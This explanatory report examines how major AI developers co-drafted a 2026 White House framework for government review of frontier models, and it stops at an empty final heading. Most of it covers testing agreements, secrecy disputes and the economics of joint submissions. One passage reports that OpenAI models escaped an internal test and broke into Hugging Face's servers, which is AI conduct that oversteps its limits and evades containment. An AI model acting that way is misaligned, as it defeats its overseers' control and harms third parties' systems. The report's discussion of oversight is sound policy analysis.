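# How AI developers help write government safety frameworks, and what their joint submissions change

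## How developers take part in writing government safety frameworks

In July 2026, the competing AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent the White House a joint set of edits to an unpublished draft on government review of the most capable AI models before release, according to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider. The draft was a safety framework, a government document on how developers of advanced AI should test, report on, secure or release their models. Most safety frameworks concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Officials rarely write a safety framework alone. They ask developers for help because developers have the models and much of the knowledge of how to test them. That help ranges from a letter of opinion to finished sentences for the framework.

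The White House framework is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which called for it, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Developers that refuse to follow the framework may still face consequences. Data Privacy and Security Insider expects the framework's norms to reach ordinary businesses through contract terms, audit rights and procurement questionnaires. The government can also put pressure on developers in other ways. In June 2026, it effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026).

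Co-drafting means proposing or editing a rule's wording, not only stating views on it. For example, a company co-drafts when it changes "ten days" to "thirty" in the rule's text, but not when it only tells the agency that the deadline is too short. A joint submission is one set of comments or edits that two or more competing companies send to a government together. The July 2026 edits were both co-drafting and a joint submission.

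### The offices and bodies involved

The Office of the National Cyber Director, which sent the three companies the White House draft, advises the president on cybersecurity. Congress created it in 2021. It is a policy office, not a regulator, so it cannot license models or fine developers.

Testing is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, was renamed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and by late October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for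 Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some agencies still writing "AI", and the center's main agreements with developers use the name CAISI.

Those agreements are voluntary, and CAISI depends on them for access to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. The newer agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions can show what a model could do if someone got past its safeguards, which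 its refusals can otherwise hide. By May 2026 CAISI had reportedly completed dozens of evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026).

Political changes can alter the terms. CAISI renegotiated the two 2024 agreements after the change of administration to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to a NIST announcement that OrangeSlices AI reprinted in *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

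CAISI also has duties that may conflict, because it both tests developers' models and defends developers against foreign regulation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to serve as industry's main point of contact in the US government and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, such as AI help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It should also help industry develop voluntary standards and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments.

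Companies also help build CAISI's tests. Scale AI, which makes evaluations for governments and businesses, released a chemistry test called DualChem in October 2026 under a research agreement with the center. It has 600 questions on topics where knowledge could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The government chose the subject, and Scale's head of policy said that policy decisions must stay with the government. Such work doesn't change a framework's wording, but it can change the framework's effect, because what required testing reveals depends on how thorough the tests are.

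CAISI's nearest counterpart in the European Union is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Unlike CAISI, which relies on agreements, the office gets its authority from the Act, and the Commission can fine developers that break it. Developers also took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for these models, a process the office organised.

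Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to notices in the Forum's *Publications*. Campus Technology (2023) reported that, at the launch, members had to develop and deploy frontier models, be dedicated to their safety, take part in joint initiatives and share research. The first condition excludes companies that only use frontier models, along with universities and advocacy groups. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes an agreement the members signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

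Between September 2024 and March 2026, the Forum posted five comments to the US government. They covered NIST's draft guideline on the misuse of AI models, chemical and biological models, the AI Action Plan, an outline for a standard on testing, and the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Forum also testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026. It publishes briefs and technical reports on topics such as how to set the capability thresholds at which a developer must add safeguards. Officials can borrow from these even if no one submits a comment. The Forum lists no comment on the White House framework, although all three companies that edited the draft are founding members.

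### Five forms of input

Developers' views reach a government text by several routes, and outsiders can follow some of them much better than others.

| Form of input | An AI example | Who sees the draft | Who sees the comments | Must the government answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate comments on a public docket | CAISI's draft guidance on measuring "uplift", open until February 2027 | Anyone | Anyone, if the agency posts them | For a proposed binding rule, yes; for guidance, no |
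| Comments by a trade body | The Frontier Model Forum on NIST's draft misuse guideline, September 2024 | Anyone | Anyone; the Forum posts its own | As above |
| A joint letter | Advocacy groups asking the White House to publish its framework, September 2026 | Depends on the text; here, not the signers | Anyone, if the signers release it | No |
| Marked-up edits to an unpublished draft | The July 2026 edits to the White House framework | Companies that officials choose | Officials and the companies | No |
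| Commitments negotiated with officials | The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", September 2026 | The negotiators, until the announcement | The negotiators | No |

The split answer in the first row comes from US administrative law. Before an agency can finalize a binding rule, it must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones, a process called notice and comment. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Guidance does not require notice and comment. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on how to measure uplift, the help a model adds to what a person could already do. Because the document will not be binding, NIST may accept one suggestion and drop another without giving a reason. Readers can at least compare the draft with the final text and, where the agency posts them, with the comments.

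A trade body's comment leaves less of a public record. The Forum's comments resemble joint submissions because its members compete with each other, but they show only the position the members settled on, not which company wanted a stricter line and which argued against it.

People can sign a joint letter without having read the text it concerns. *Exclusive: Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September 2026 to ask it to publish the framework, which they had not seen. The signers were advocacy groups, but rival developers can also write joint letters. A letter puts pressure on officials mainly through publicity, and it is poorly suited to changing a particular sentence in a framework.

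Marked-up edits, which the press often calls "red lines", are changes written directly onto a draft. They are the most exact of these forms and among the hardest for an outsider to trace when the draft is unpublished. Officials also decide who gets to make them. Stan (2026) objected in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview of the White House framework, and Nolan (2026) reported discontent among smaller labs in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House replied that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three. Discussing a finished text with a company does not give it a chance to edit the draft.

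Companies sign negotiated commitments. They need no formal right of reply because they can refuse to sign. The White House used negotiated commitments for AI in 2023 and again at the end of September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment after a roundtable with Trump.

Some influence comes before there is a draft to comment on. In late April 2026, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for what became the June order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described one option under discussion, a working group of technology executives and officials that would design the oversight process itself. The Office of the National Cyber Director held another briefing on May 19 for companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI, according to Reuters'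 *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). In June, OpenAI published a complete proposal for a federal framework, which would, among other things, write recent and pending state laws into federal law, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains. If officials adopt a company's idea at this stage, the company doesn't need to edit the draft later, so a count of edits would understate its influence.

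### What makes a rule strong or weak

The strength of a rule depends on what it demands, how precisely, whom it covers, how anyone checks compliance, and what follows a breach. A single text can be strong in some of these respects and weak in others. The Joint Commitment demands independent audits and internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, roughly whether the model does what its developers intend. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the assessment requirements as broad, so the commitment is not very precise. It covers only its six signers. The provisions for checking compliance look firmer, with outside evaluators and an independent board-level committee to review progress reports. The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding".

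The White House has classified the threshold that determines which models its framework covers, and shares it with developers only "as appropriate", according to The Next Web. Anyone without access to the threshold cannot tell which developers the framework places demands on.

A rule's strength is separate from whether companies obey it. Companies may ignore a strong rule, or comply fully with a weak one because it requires only what they were already doing.

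Precision is the part most likely to mislead a reader who compares two drafts, because an edit can make a rule clearer and weaker at once. Suppose that a draft framework contains this invented clause:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer should test it for capabilities that could cause serious harm.

A company returns it as:

> At least ten days before offering a frontier model to the general public, a developer should run the government's cyber benchmark on it and report the score.

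The second version is much clearer, but it demands less. It names a test and a deadline, so an official could establish in an afternoon whether the developer had complied. However, the clause now covers only cyber capabilities, so a developer no longer has to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The words "to the general public" also allow a company to give the model to business partners without testing it. By contrast, the White House procedure described by Schwartz and Palazzolo in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework* has developers submit models before releasing them to partners as well as to the public.

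The company can fairly reply that the first version let each developer choose its own test, decide what counted as serious harm and declare the duty met. On that view, the edit replaced a broad promise that nobody could check with a narrow, checkable one. How much the edit weakened the clause therefore depends on who would have interpreted the original. A regulator with legal powers could have read "serious harm" strictly and enforced the broad clause, but in a voluntary framework the developer would probably have been its only interpreter. The company could instead have kept the general duty and added the benchmark as a minimum, which would have made the clause clearer without weakening it. Readers need to check what the new wording removed to tell whether an edit clarifies a clause or narrows it.

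Real submissions raise the same difficulty. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum asks that such mechanisms be "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes". It warns against making them too broad for anyone to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. The principle is reasonable, but it does not settle which incidents a developer would have to report. A regulator could adopt it in full and still produce either a demanding list or a very short one.

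## The joint edits to the White House framework of 2026

### The May draft and the June order

The White House framework began as an instruction in an executive order, and companies asked for changes while the order was still a draft. The May 2026 version gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before release. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks joined AI developers at the May 19 briefing on the plan. They also reported that Trump could sign the order as soon as that Thursday.

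The White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting top AI executives (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Politico published the leaked draft on May 22. The Next Web (2026) later described a turf battle between the Commerce Department, national security officials and pro-industry aides, and reported that Trump had scrapped the signing because he feared the order would slow American AI development.

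On June 2 Trump signed an order that was nearly identical to the leaked version, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The Washington lobbying firm BGR Group compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. It also requires officials to consult the commerce secretary, whose department houses the testing center CAISI.

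The shorter window is the clearest case in this episode of the text changing towards what companies had asked for, but it is weaker evidence that the companies caused the change. Trump had his own objections to the May draft, and pro-industry aides were fighting over it inside the government, so the 30-day window may have been a compromise among officials as much as a concession to developers.

The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to "design a voluntary framework with AI developers". Officials were therefore following the order when they sent developers a draft in July. The order did not specify which developers should take part or whether the work should be private.

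Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access to the model "for a period of up to 30 days" and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early. The order also requires protections for models shared with the government, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

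The 30-day review in the order comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe it as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give its partners a month with a model before the public launch, and the government uses its full 30 days, the developer has to give the government the model about two months before the launch rather than one.

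The order also fixed much of the framework's scope. It told officials to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models cross the threshold. A model that was poor at hacking would fall below that threshold even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Because the order also ruled out mandatory licensing, the companies that received the July draft could shape how the review would work, but not whether it would be compulsory.

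### The July draft and the edits

Officials had until August 1. On July 29, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a final version was close, but that it was still unclear how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the framework was "truly voluntary after all". The last doubt was reasonable, since the government had used export controls against two Anthropic models only weeks earlier.

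By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had probably already received the draft. Reports agree that the three companies responded, but they describe the response differently. Data Privacy and Security Insider wrote that the Office of the National Cyber Director had "reportedly" circulated the draft and that the companies "jointly submitted edits". Fortune (2026), relaying Politico, wrote that the three had reviewed a draft and submitted edits, but did not describe the edits as joint. Axios wrote that the three labs "gave the administration feedback" and later, in *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, that "industry sent back red lines".

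There is therefore stronger evidence that the edits exist than that the companies made them jointly. The Fortune and Axios accounts are consistent with three companies agreeing on one text, but equally consistent with each company returning its own marked-up copy in the same week. The difference matters because separate copies would have shown officials where the companies disagreed, while a joint text would not.

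The reports also differ on timing. Fortune's summary of Politico puts both the review and the edits in late July. Axios says only that the feedback came in the period leading up to the deadline. The Information also reported that the draft was shared in late July, but said the administration had been taking companies' feedback since June, so the edits may have been the last round of a longer exchange. The account hardest to reconcile with the others is from the news site Semafor, which reported on August 4 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had "yet to see details of the framework". Semafor's sources may have meant the finished version, in which case the three companies had seen a draft but did not yet know what officials had done with their edits.

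According to secondhand accounts of Politico's reporting, the government accepted a request from the companies to let developers continue A/B testing without government interference. In A/B testing, developers give different versions of a model to different users and compare the results. No one has publicly connected any other provision to the companies' requests.

The request has a practical basis, because developers adjust their models often and reviewing every new version could delay each test. Exempting small changes would also save government testers from examining versions that hardly differ. However, if the exemption doesn't limit how much a version can change or how many people can use it, a developer could release a much more capable model to millions of users and describe the release as a test. The reports do not give the exemption's wording, so it is unclear whether the one the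 companies obtained includes such limits.

### The August 4 meeting

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that discussions with industry about next steps were under way. The official would not describe the framework's contents. Axios pointed out that the June order had classified the benchmark but not the framework. The official did not dispute this, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

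Company staff went to the White House the next day to go through the text. The Office of the National Cyber Director hosted the meeting, according to The Information. Forlini (2026), in Fortune, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among the attendees, and other outlets added Google. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, Axios reported, so the companies have since been working largely from memory.

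Accounts differ on whether the text was still open to change. Forlini called it the "current draft", while The Information and Axios described a completed framework. Officials asked the companies to submit models as close to their public release as possible, rather than early versions, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. Testing these later versions better reflects what users will receive, but leaves less time to fix problems before the planned launch.

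The White House also told the companies that it would not publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* first reported the decision, citing three sources. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) added that officials still planned a public event later in August to promote the framework.

### What the framework reportedly contains

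Nearly everything known about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended the August meetings or heard about them. The table compares the reported provisions with the June order to help separate what the companies might have changed from what was settled before they saw a draft.

| Reported provision | What the June order already said | Do reports tie it to the companies' edits? |
|---|---|---|
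| Only closed models are covered, and nothing restricts open models after their release | Nothing about open or closed models | No |
| A covered model has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks, with neither term clearly defined | A classified benchmark of cyber capabilities sets the threshold | No |
| The government has up to 30 days with a model before release | The same limit | No; the limit is older than the edits |
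| Employees have limited access to the model during the review | Protections against insider risk | No |
| The model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it | Confidentiality and cybersecurity protections | No |
| There is no process for companies to report incidents publicly | Nothing about incidents | No |
| Developers may continue A/B testing without interference | Nothing about A/B testing | Yes, but only at second hand |

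The access limits and logs are the provisions developers would most obviously want. A frontier model is among its owner's most valuable property, and a copy on a government system is another that someone could steal. But the order had already required such protections, so the companies could at most have influenced how strict they were.

The exemption for open models is harder to explain. These models are usually open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. The June order does not mention it, so officials added it in June or July, while the three companies were giving feedback.

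Even so, other companies had a stronger reason to ask for the exemption than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to closed models. A review that applies only to closed models puts a burden on them that their open-weight competitors escape. A public letter of July 24 urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Microsoft, which hosts the letter, said more than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3, EconoTimes reported in *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who also advocates open models, met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the August meeting, according to Axios. This does not prove that Nvidia or the letter's signers won the exemption, but it makes them at least as likely a source of it as the three companies that edited the draft.

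The exemption may not last. Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

The definition of a covered model also appears to have changed between June and August. The order refers only to cyber capabilities, while the framework reportedly refers to national security risks in general. That wording could cover more models, including those that might help with biological weapons, but it is also vague enough for a developer to argue that its model is not covered. According to one of Axios' sources, the government in effect tells companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. Such vagueness could help a developer avoid review but would make it harder to plan a launch, and Axios found companies asking for clarity early.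 It is therefore hard to guess from the wording alone what the three companies would have requested.

### Objections to the secrecy

The White House's critics had different objections. Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, were mainly worried about unpredictable government power over developers. In their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), dated August 3, they accepted that the government might have had real security reasons for restricting models in June, but objected that it had acted case by case, under unpublished standards, and had negotiated the outcome privately with Anthropic.

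The senators' argument was partly commercial. They said some customers will build on Chinese models if they cannot tell whether the government will suddenly cut off an American one. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the government's June action against Anthropic. They wanted Congress to set up the review process by statute, and in the meantime asked the administration to answer nine questions within 30 days. One was whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. Another was how officials record their requests for a developer to change a model, including informal requests made under the threat of export controls.

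The government can also pressure the companies. In July the three developers were editing a text written by an administration that had recently shown it could take a model off the market, so they may have asked for less than they wanted.

Smaller developers had a different complaint. Semafor reported that companies officials had not briefed might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it. Critics quoted by Nolan worried that Washington was giving some companies a head start. Developers that know how the review works can schedule launches around it and prepare their security in advance. Others may discover late that they need another month. However, some smaller companies did attend on August 4.

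Open-weight developers have less reason to object while the exemption lasts, because the framework places no requirements on them. If officials remove the exemption, these developers will be subject to rules they did not help write.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 28 advocacy groups sent to the White House on September 9, made the broader case for publication. The groups accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security or confidentiality, but wanted it to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that sharing a framework with only the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework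 while considering its own AI laws.

The letter describes capture as a risk but does not allege that it had happened. It could hardly have gone further, because it was written by people who had seen neither the framework nor the edits.

On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on September 1 it sued them to speed up the response. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group argued that the information would soon lose its value, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and each release may go through the secret process. It said it was not seeking the classified benchmark or thresholds.

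Protect Democracy also contrasted the government's secrecy with how OpenAI had handled a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By August 26, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research groups had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy argued that outside experts working on this kind of failure could not tell whether the government's review tested for it. This objection is practical as well as democratic, because if the government relies on companies for expertise, secrecy prevents experts outside those companies from correcting its mistakes.

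The White House has answered these criticisms only in part. It mentioned talking to "many more" companies but did not say whether any of them had received a draft to edit. After Axios reported the lack of public incident reporting, an official said that the White House "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on implementation. According to TechRadar, it has also defended keeping aspects of the evaluation confidential. That argument is strongest for the benchmark, since a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them, and an attacker might learn which weaknesses the government was looking for. It is weaker for other details, such as the length of the review or the rules for choosing trusted partners, because publishing them would not reveal how to pass the test.

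The framework was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On October 6, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators had asked officials about industry influence on the framework. A week later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it, and described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system.

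In November and December the White House became more closely involved with the testers and the developers. Staff at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. On December 3 the leaders of Trump's AI task force and of AI companies set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord appears to be September's Joint Commitment, whose terms are public enough for reporters to follow its progress. The August framework gives the public no comparable way to check what the companies and the government are doing.

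### What the record shows about influence

To measure the effect of the July edits, a researcher would need the officials' draft, the companies' marked-up version and the finished framework. Comparing the draft with the finished framework would show what changed, but only the marked-up version would show which changes the companies had requested and which requests officials had rejected. Suppose the companies proposed forty changes and officials accepted three minor ones. A reader who saw only those three would know that the companies had influenced the text, but not that officials had rejected the other 37 changes.

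Even the three companies may be unable to make the comparison. They presumably know what they asked for, but if Axios' account of the August meeting is right, they had to check the finished text against their edits without keeping a copy.

The lawsuit may not reveal the edits either. Protect Democracy summarizes its request as the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, and the process and criteria for granting access to models. That list includes neither the July draft nor the edits, and agencies can often withhold drafts under disclosure law. If the group wins, the public may learn what the framework requires without learning who asked for those requirements. A full answer to the two senators who asked about industry influence could reveal more about the edits than publishing the framework would.

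The evidence so far shows much more clearly that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had early access to the framework than that their edits changed it. They could respond to a draft before most of the industry, Congress or the public had seen any version. The accepted request on A/B testing suggests that their response changed at least one provision, although the evidence is second-hand. The shorter review window is better documented, but it dates from before the July draft, and others also disliked the longer one.

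There is no report that the July draft required public incident reporting, and the June order had not asked for it. The lack of such a requirement in the framework therefore doesn't show that the companies had one removed, even though public reporting would have been awkward for OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face in the same month that the company edited the draft.

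## Why competing developers submit a single text

The reports on the July 2026 edits do not explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have written them together. Economic theory suggests several reasons, and the companies' own policy proposals and US antitrust law give some idea of how far each applies.

### The gains from acting together

Commenting on a draft requires lawyers as well as engineers who know how long a test takes to run. Three companies that write one set of edits together do this work only once. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups organise such work more easily than large ones. If a change to a rule is worth $6 million and three companies share the benefit equally, each gains $2 million, which easily pays for a few weeks of legal work. If six million subscribers share the same benefit, each gains a dollar,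 which is too little to make reading a draft worthwhile, especially when they would get the dollar anyway if someone else read it.

Saving money is a weak explanation for the July edits, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each afford to mark up a framework alone. Olson's argument better explains why developers comment and the public mostly doesn't than why three developers would send one text.

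A shared position also makes it harder for officials to use one company against another. For example, if a developer calls a 30-day review unworkable, officials can quote a rival that wrote separately that it could manage 30 days. They won't have that evidence if both companies have instead signed a text asking for 14 days.

But the companies may not stay united for long. Any of them can still lobby alone or publicly ask for more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Acting together can also make officials suspicious. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that when AI companies sought an antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". In other words, it thought the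 companies wanted protection from competitors.

Developers also want one rule instead of several. California, New York and Illinois have each passed AI transparency laws, and a developer may have to file different reports on the same incident if governments define it differently. Governments are more likely to adopt the same wording if the main developers agree on one text than if each developer proposes its own.

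The objection to a single rule is that it can be weaker than the strictest rule it replaces. Developers disagree about this. Anthropic (2026) argues that Congress should leave state laws in place unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's own proposal. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI treats state laws as a bridge to a national standard. The two companies could probably agree on how to define an incident, but they would find it harder to agree on which laws a national standard should replace.

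*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, offers a less flattering explanation. It showed that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs if it burdens competitors more. Suppose that certifying a model costs $10 million. That is 1% of revenue for a developer earning $1 billion a year, but 20% for one earning $50 million. The smaller developer may have to raise its prices or leave the market, and the larger one picks up its customers. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* makes a similar point about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would require.

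Some evidence suggests that handicapping rivals isn't the main goal. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The $50 million developer in the example would be exempt unless it spent far more than it earned. The White House framework's reported exemption for open models also favors competitors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that mainly wanted to handicap its rivals would have preferred a lower threshold and no exemption for open models. Still, a threshold protects small developers only as long as nobody lowers it, and it doesn't protect a mid-sized developer that has just crossed it.

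### Assurance that rivals will bear the same burden

A developer may accept a burdensome rule only if its competitors accept it too. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives a hypothetical example in which several companies are willing to give the government more than 30 days with a new model, but each worries about falling behind if it does so alone. A shared text could reassure each company that the others would do the same.

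Whether that reassurance is enough depends on what a company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose three companies can each run a costly safety test. If all three run it, each gains 2, because customers trust their products more and the extra business outweighs the cost. If none runs it, each gains 0. A company that runs the test while a rival skips it loses 1, because it pays for the test and the rival releases sooner. The table shows two versions of this example that differ only in what a company gains by skipping the test while the other two run it.

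| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to each company if all three test | 2 | 2 |
| Gain to a company that skips while the other two test | 1 | 5 |
| Best choice for a company that expects the other two to test | Test | Skip |
| Can a voluntary rule last? | Yes, if the companies trust each other | No |

In version A, a company that skips the test when the others test gets 1 instead of 2, so the rule needs no penalty as long as the companies trust each other to test. But a company that expects a rival to skip will also skip, to avoid losing 1, and the companies can get stuck at 0 even though all of them would prefer to test. A joint text helps by giving each company a reason to expect the others to test. Published test results would help more, because companies could then check whether their rivals had tested.

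In version B, a company gains an extra 3 by skipping the tests, and signing a joint text does not change that. Once one company skips, the other two each lose 1 if they keep testing, so they stop too. All three end up with 0, although each would have preferred 2. More trust would not make companies follow this rule, because a company that is certain its rivals will test has the most to gain from skipping. The companies would need a penalty worth more than 3, such as lost government contracts or a serious risk that binding law will follow.

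The rule in version B can also survive because developers release new models repeatedly. Suppose the companies abandon the rule for good as soon as anyone breaks it. A company that skips testing gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, while a company that keeps testing gets 2 each time. If there is a 60% chance after each release that the companies will face the same choice again, they will face it 2.5 times on average, so continued testing is also worth 5 in total. The rule can therefore last if the chance is 60% or higher.

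This condition may be hard to meet in frontier AI. A developer that thinks an early lead could decide the race will estimate the chance of another comparable round at well below 60%. The other companies also have to notice when someone skips, which is difficult if the government keeps its reviews secret.

Developers disagree about how much a delay would hurt them. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". If a month matters that much, the payoffs look more like version B. The companies in Just Security's example, which would accept a longer review if their rivals did, are closer to version A.

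A text that three companies sign also doesn't bind a fourth. If an outsider can gain 5 by skipping the test, the three will want the rule to apply to that company as well. Their motives are hard to tell apart, because a company may ask officials to extend the rule to everyone either to make the burden fair or to weaken a competitor. Their views on exemptions for small developers are more revealing. A company that wants assurance can accept exemptions, since a small developer is unlikely to overtake it during a month's delay, while one that wants to raise its rivals' costs has more reason to resist them.

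### How joint drafting changes the content

Suppose three developers are discussing how long the government should have to review a model before release. One would accept at most 14 days, another 30 and the third 45. Any of them can refuse to sign, so they settle on 14 days in the joint text, the longest review that all three will accept.

If the companies had commented separately, officials would have learned that two of the three would accept 30 days. The joint text gives them only the lowest number, 14 days. Officials can still choose 30 days, because a company can veto the joint text but not the rule. If the companies expect officials to dismiss 14 days as unserious, the most reluctant one may agree to a higher number so that the joint text has some influence.

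Companies can also trade one clause for another. Suppose the draft has a second clause on how quickly a developer must report a safety incident.

| | Longest review it would accept | Shortest reporting deadline it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 14 days | 2 days |
| Company B | 30 days | 15 days |
| Company C | 45 days | 10 days |

If the companies settle each clause separately, they get a 14-day review and a 15-day reporting deadline, the weakest position in each column. But A may care a lot about fast reports, because it could learn of a flaw in its own models from a rival's failure. B may already plan to give the government 30 days for review and not want A to release two weeks sooner. A could then agree to a 30-day review if B accepts a 10-day reporting deadline. C can accept both. The resulting text is stricter on both clauses than it would have been without the trade.

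Trades can weaken a text too. A might instead accept the 30-day review in return for an exemption for minor updates, so the review would be longer but apply to fewer releases. A company might also drop its demand for outside audits if another dropped its demand for public incident reports. Each would avoid a clause it disliked, and the framework would require neither audits nor incident reports.

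Unless the companies trade concessions, adding another signer can only lower the agreed figure or leave it unchanged. A fourth company that opposed any review before release would bring the 14 days down to zero. The other three would then have to leave that company out, offer it something in another clause or say nothing about reviews.

### What the companies could and could not ask for together

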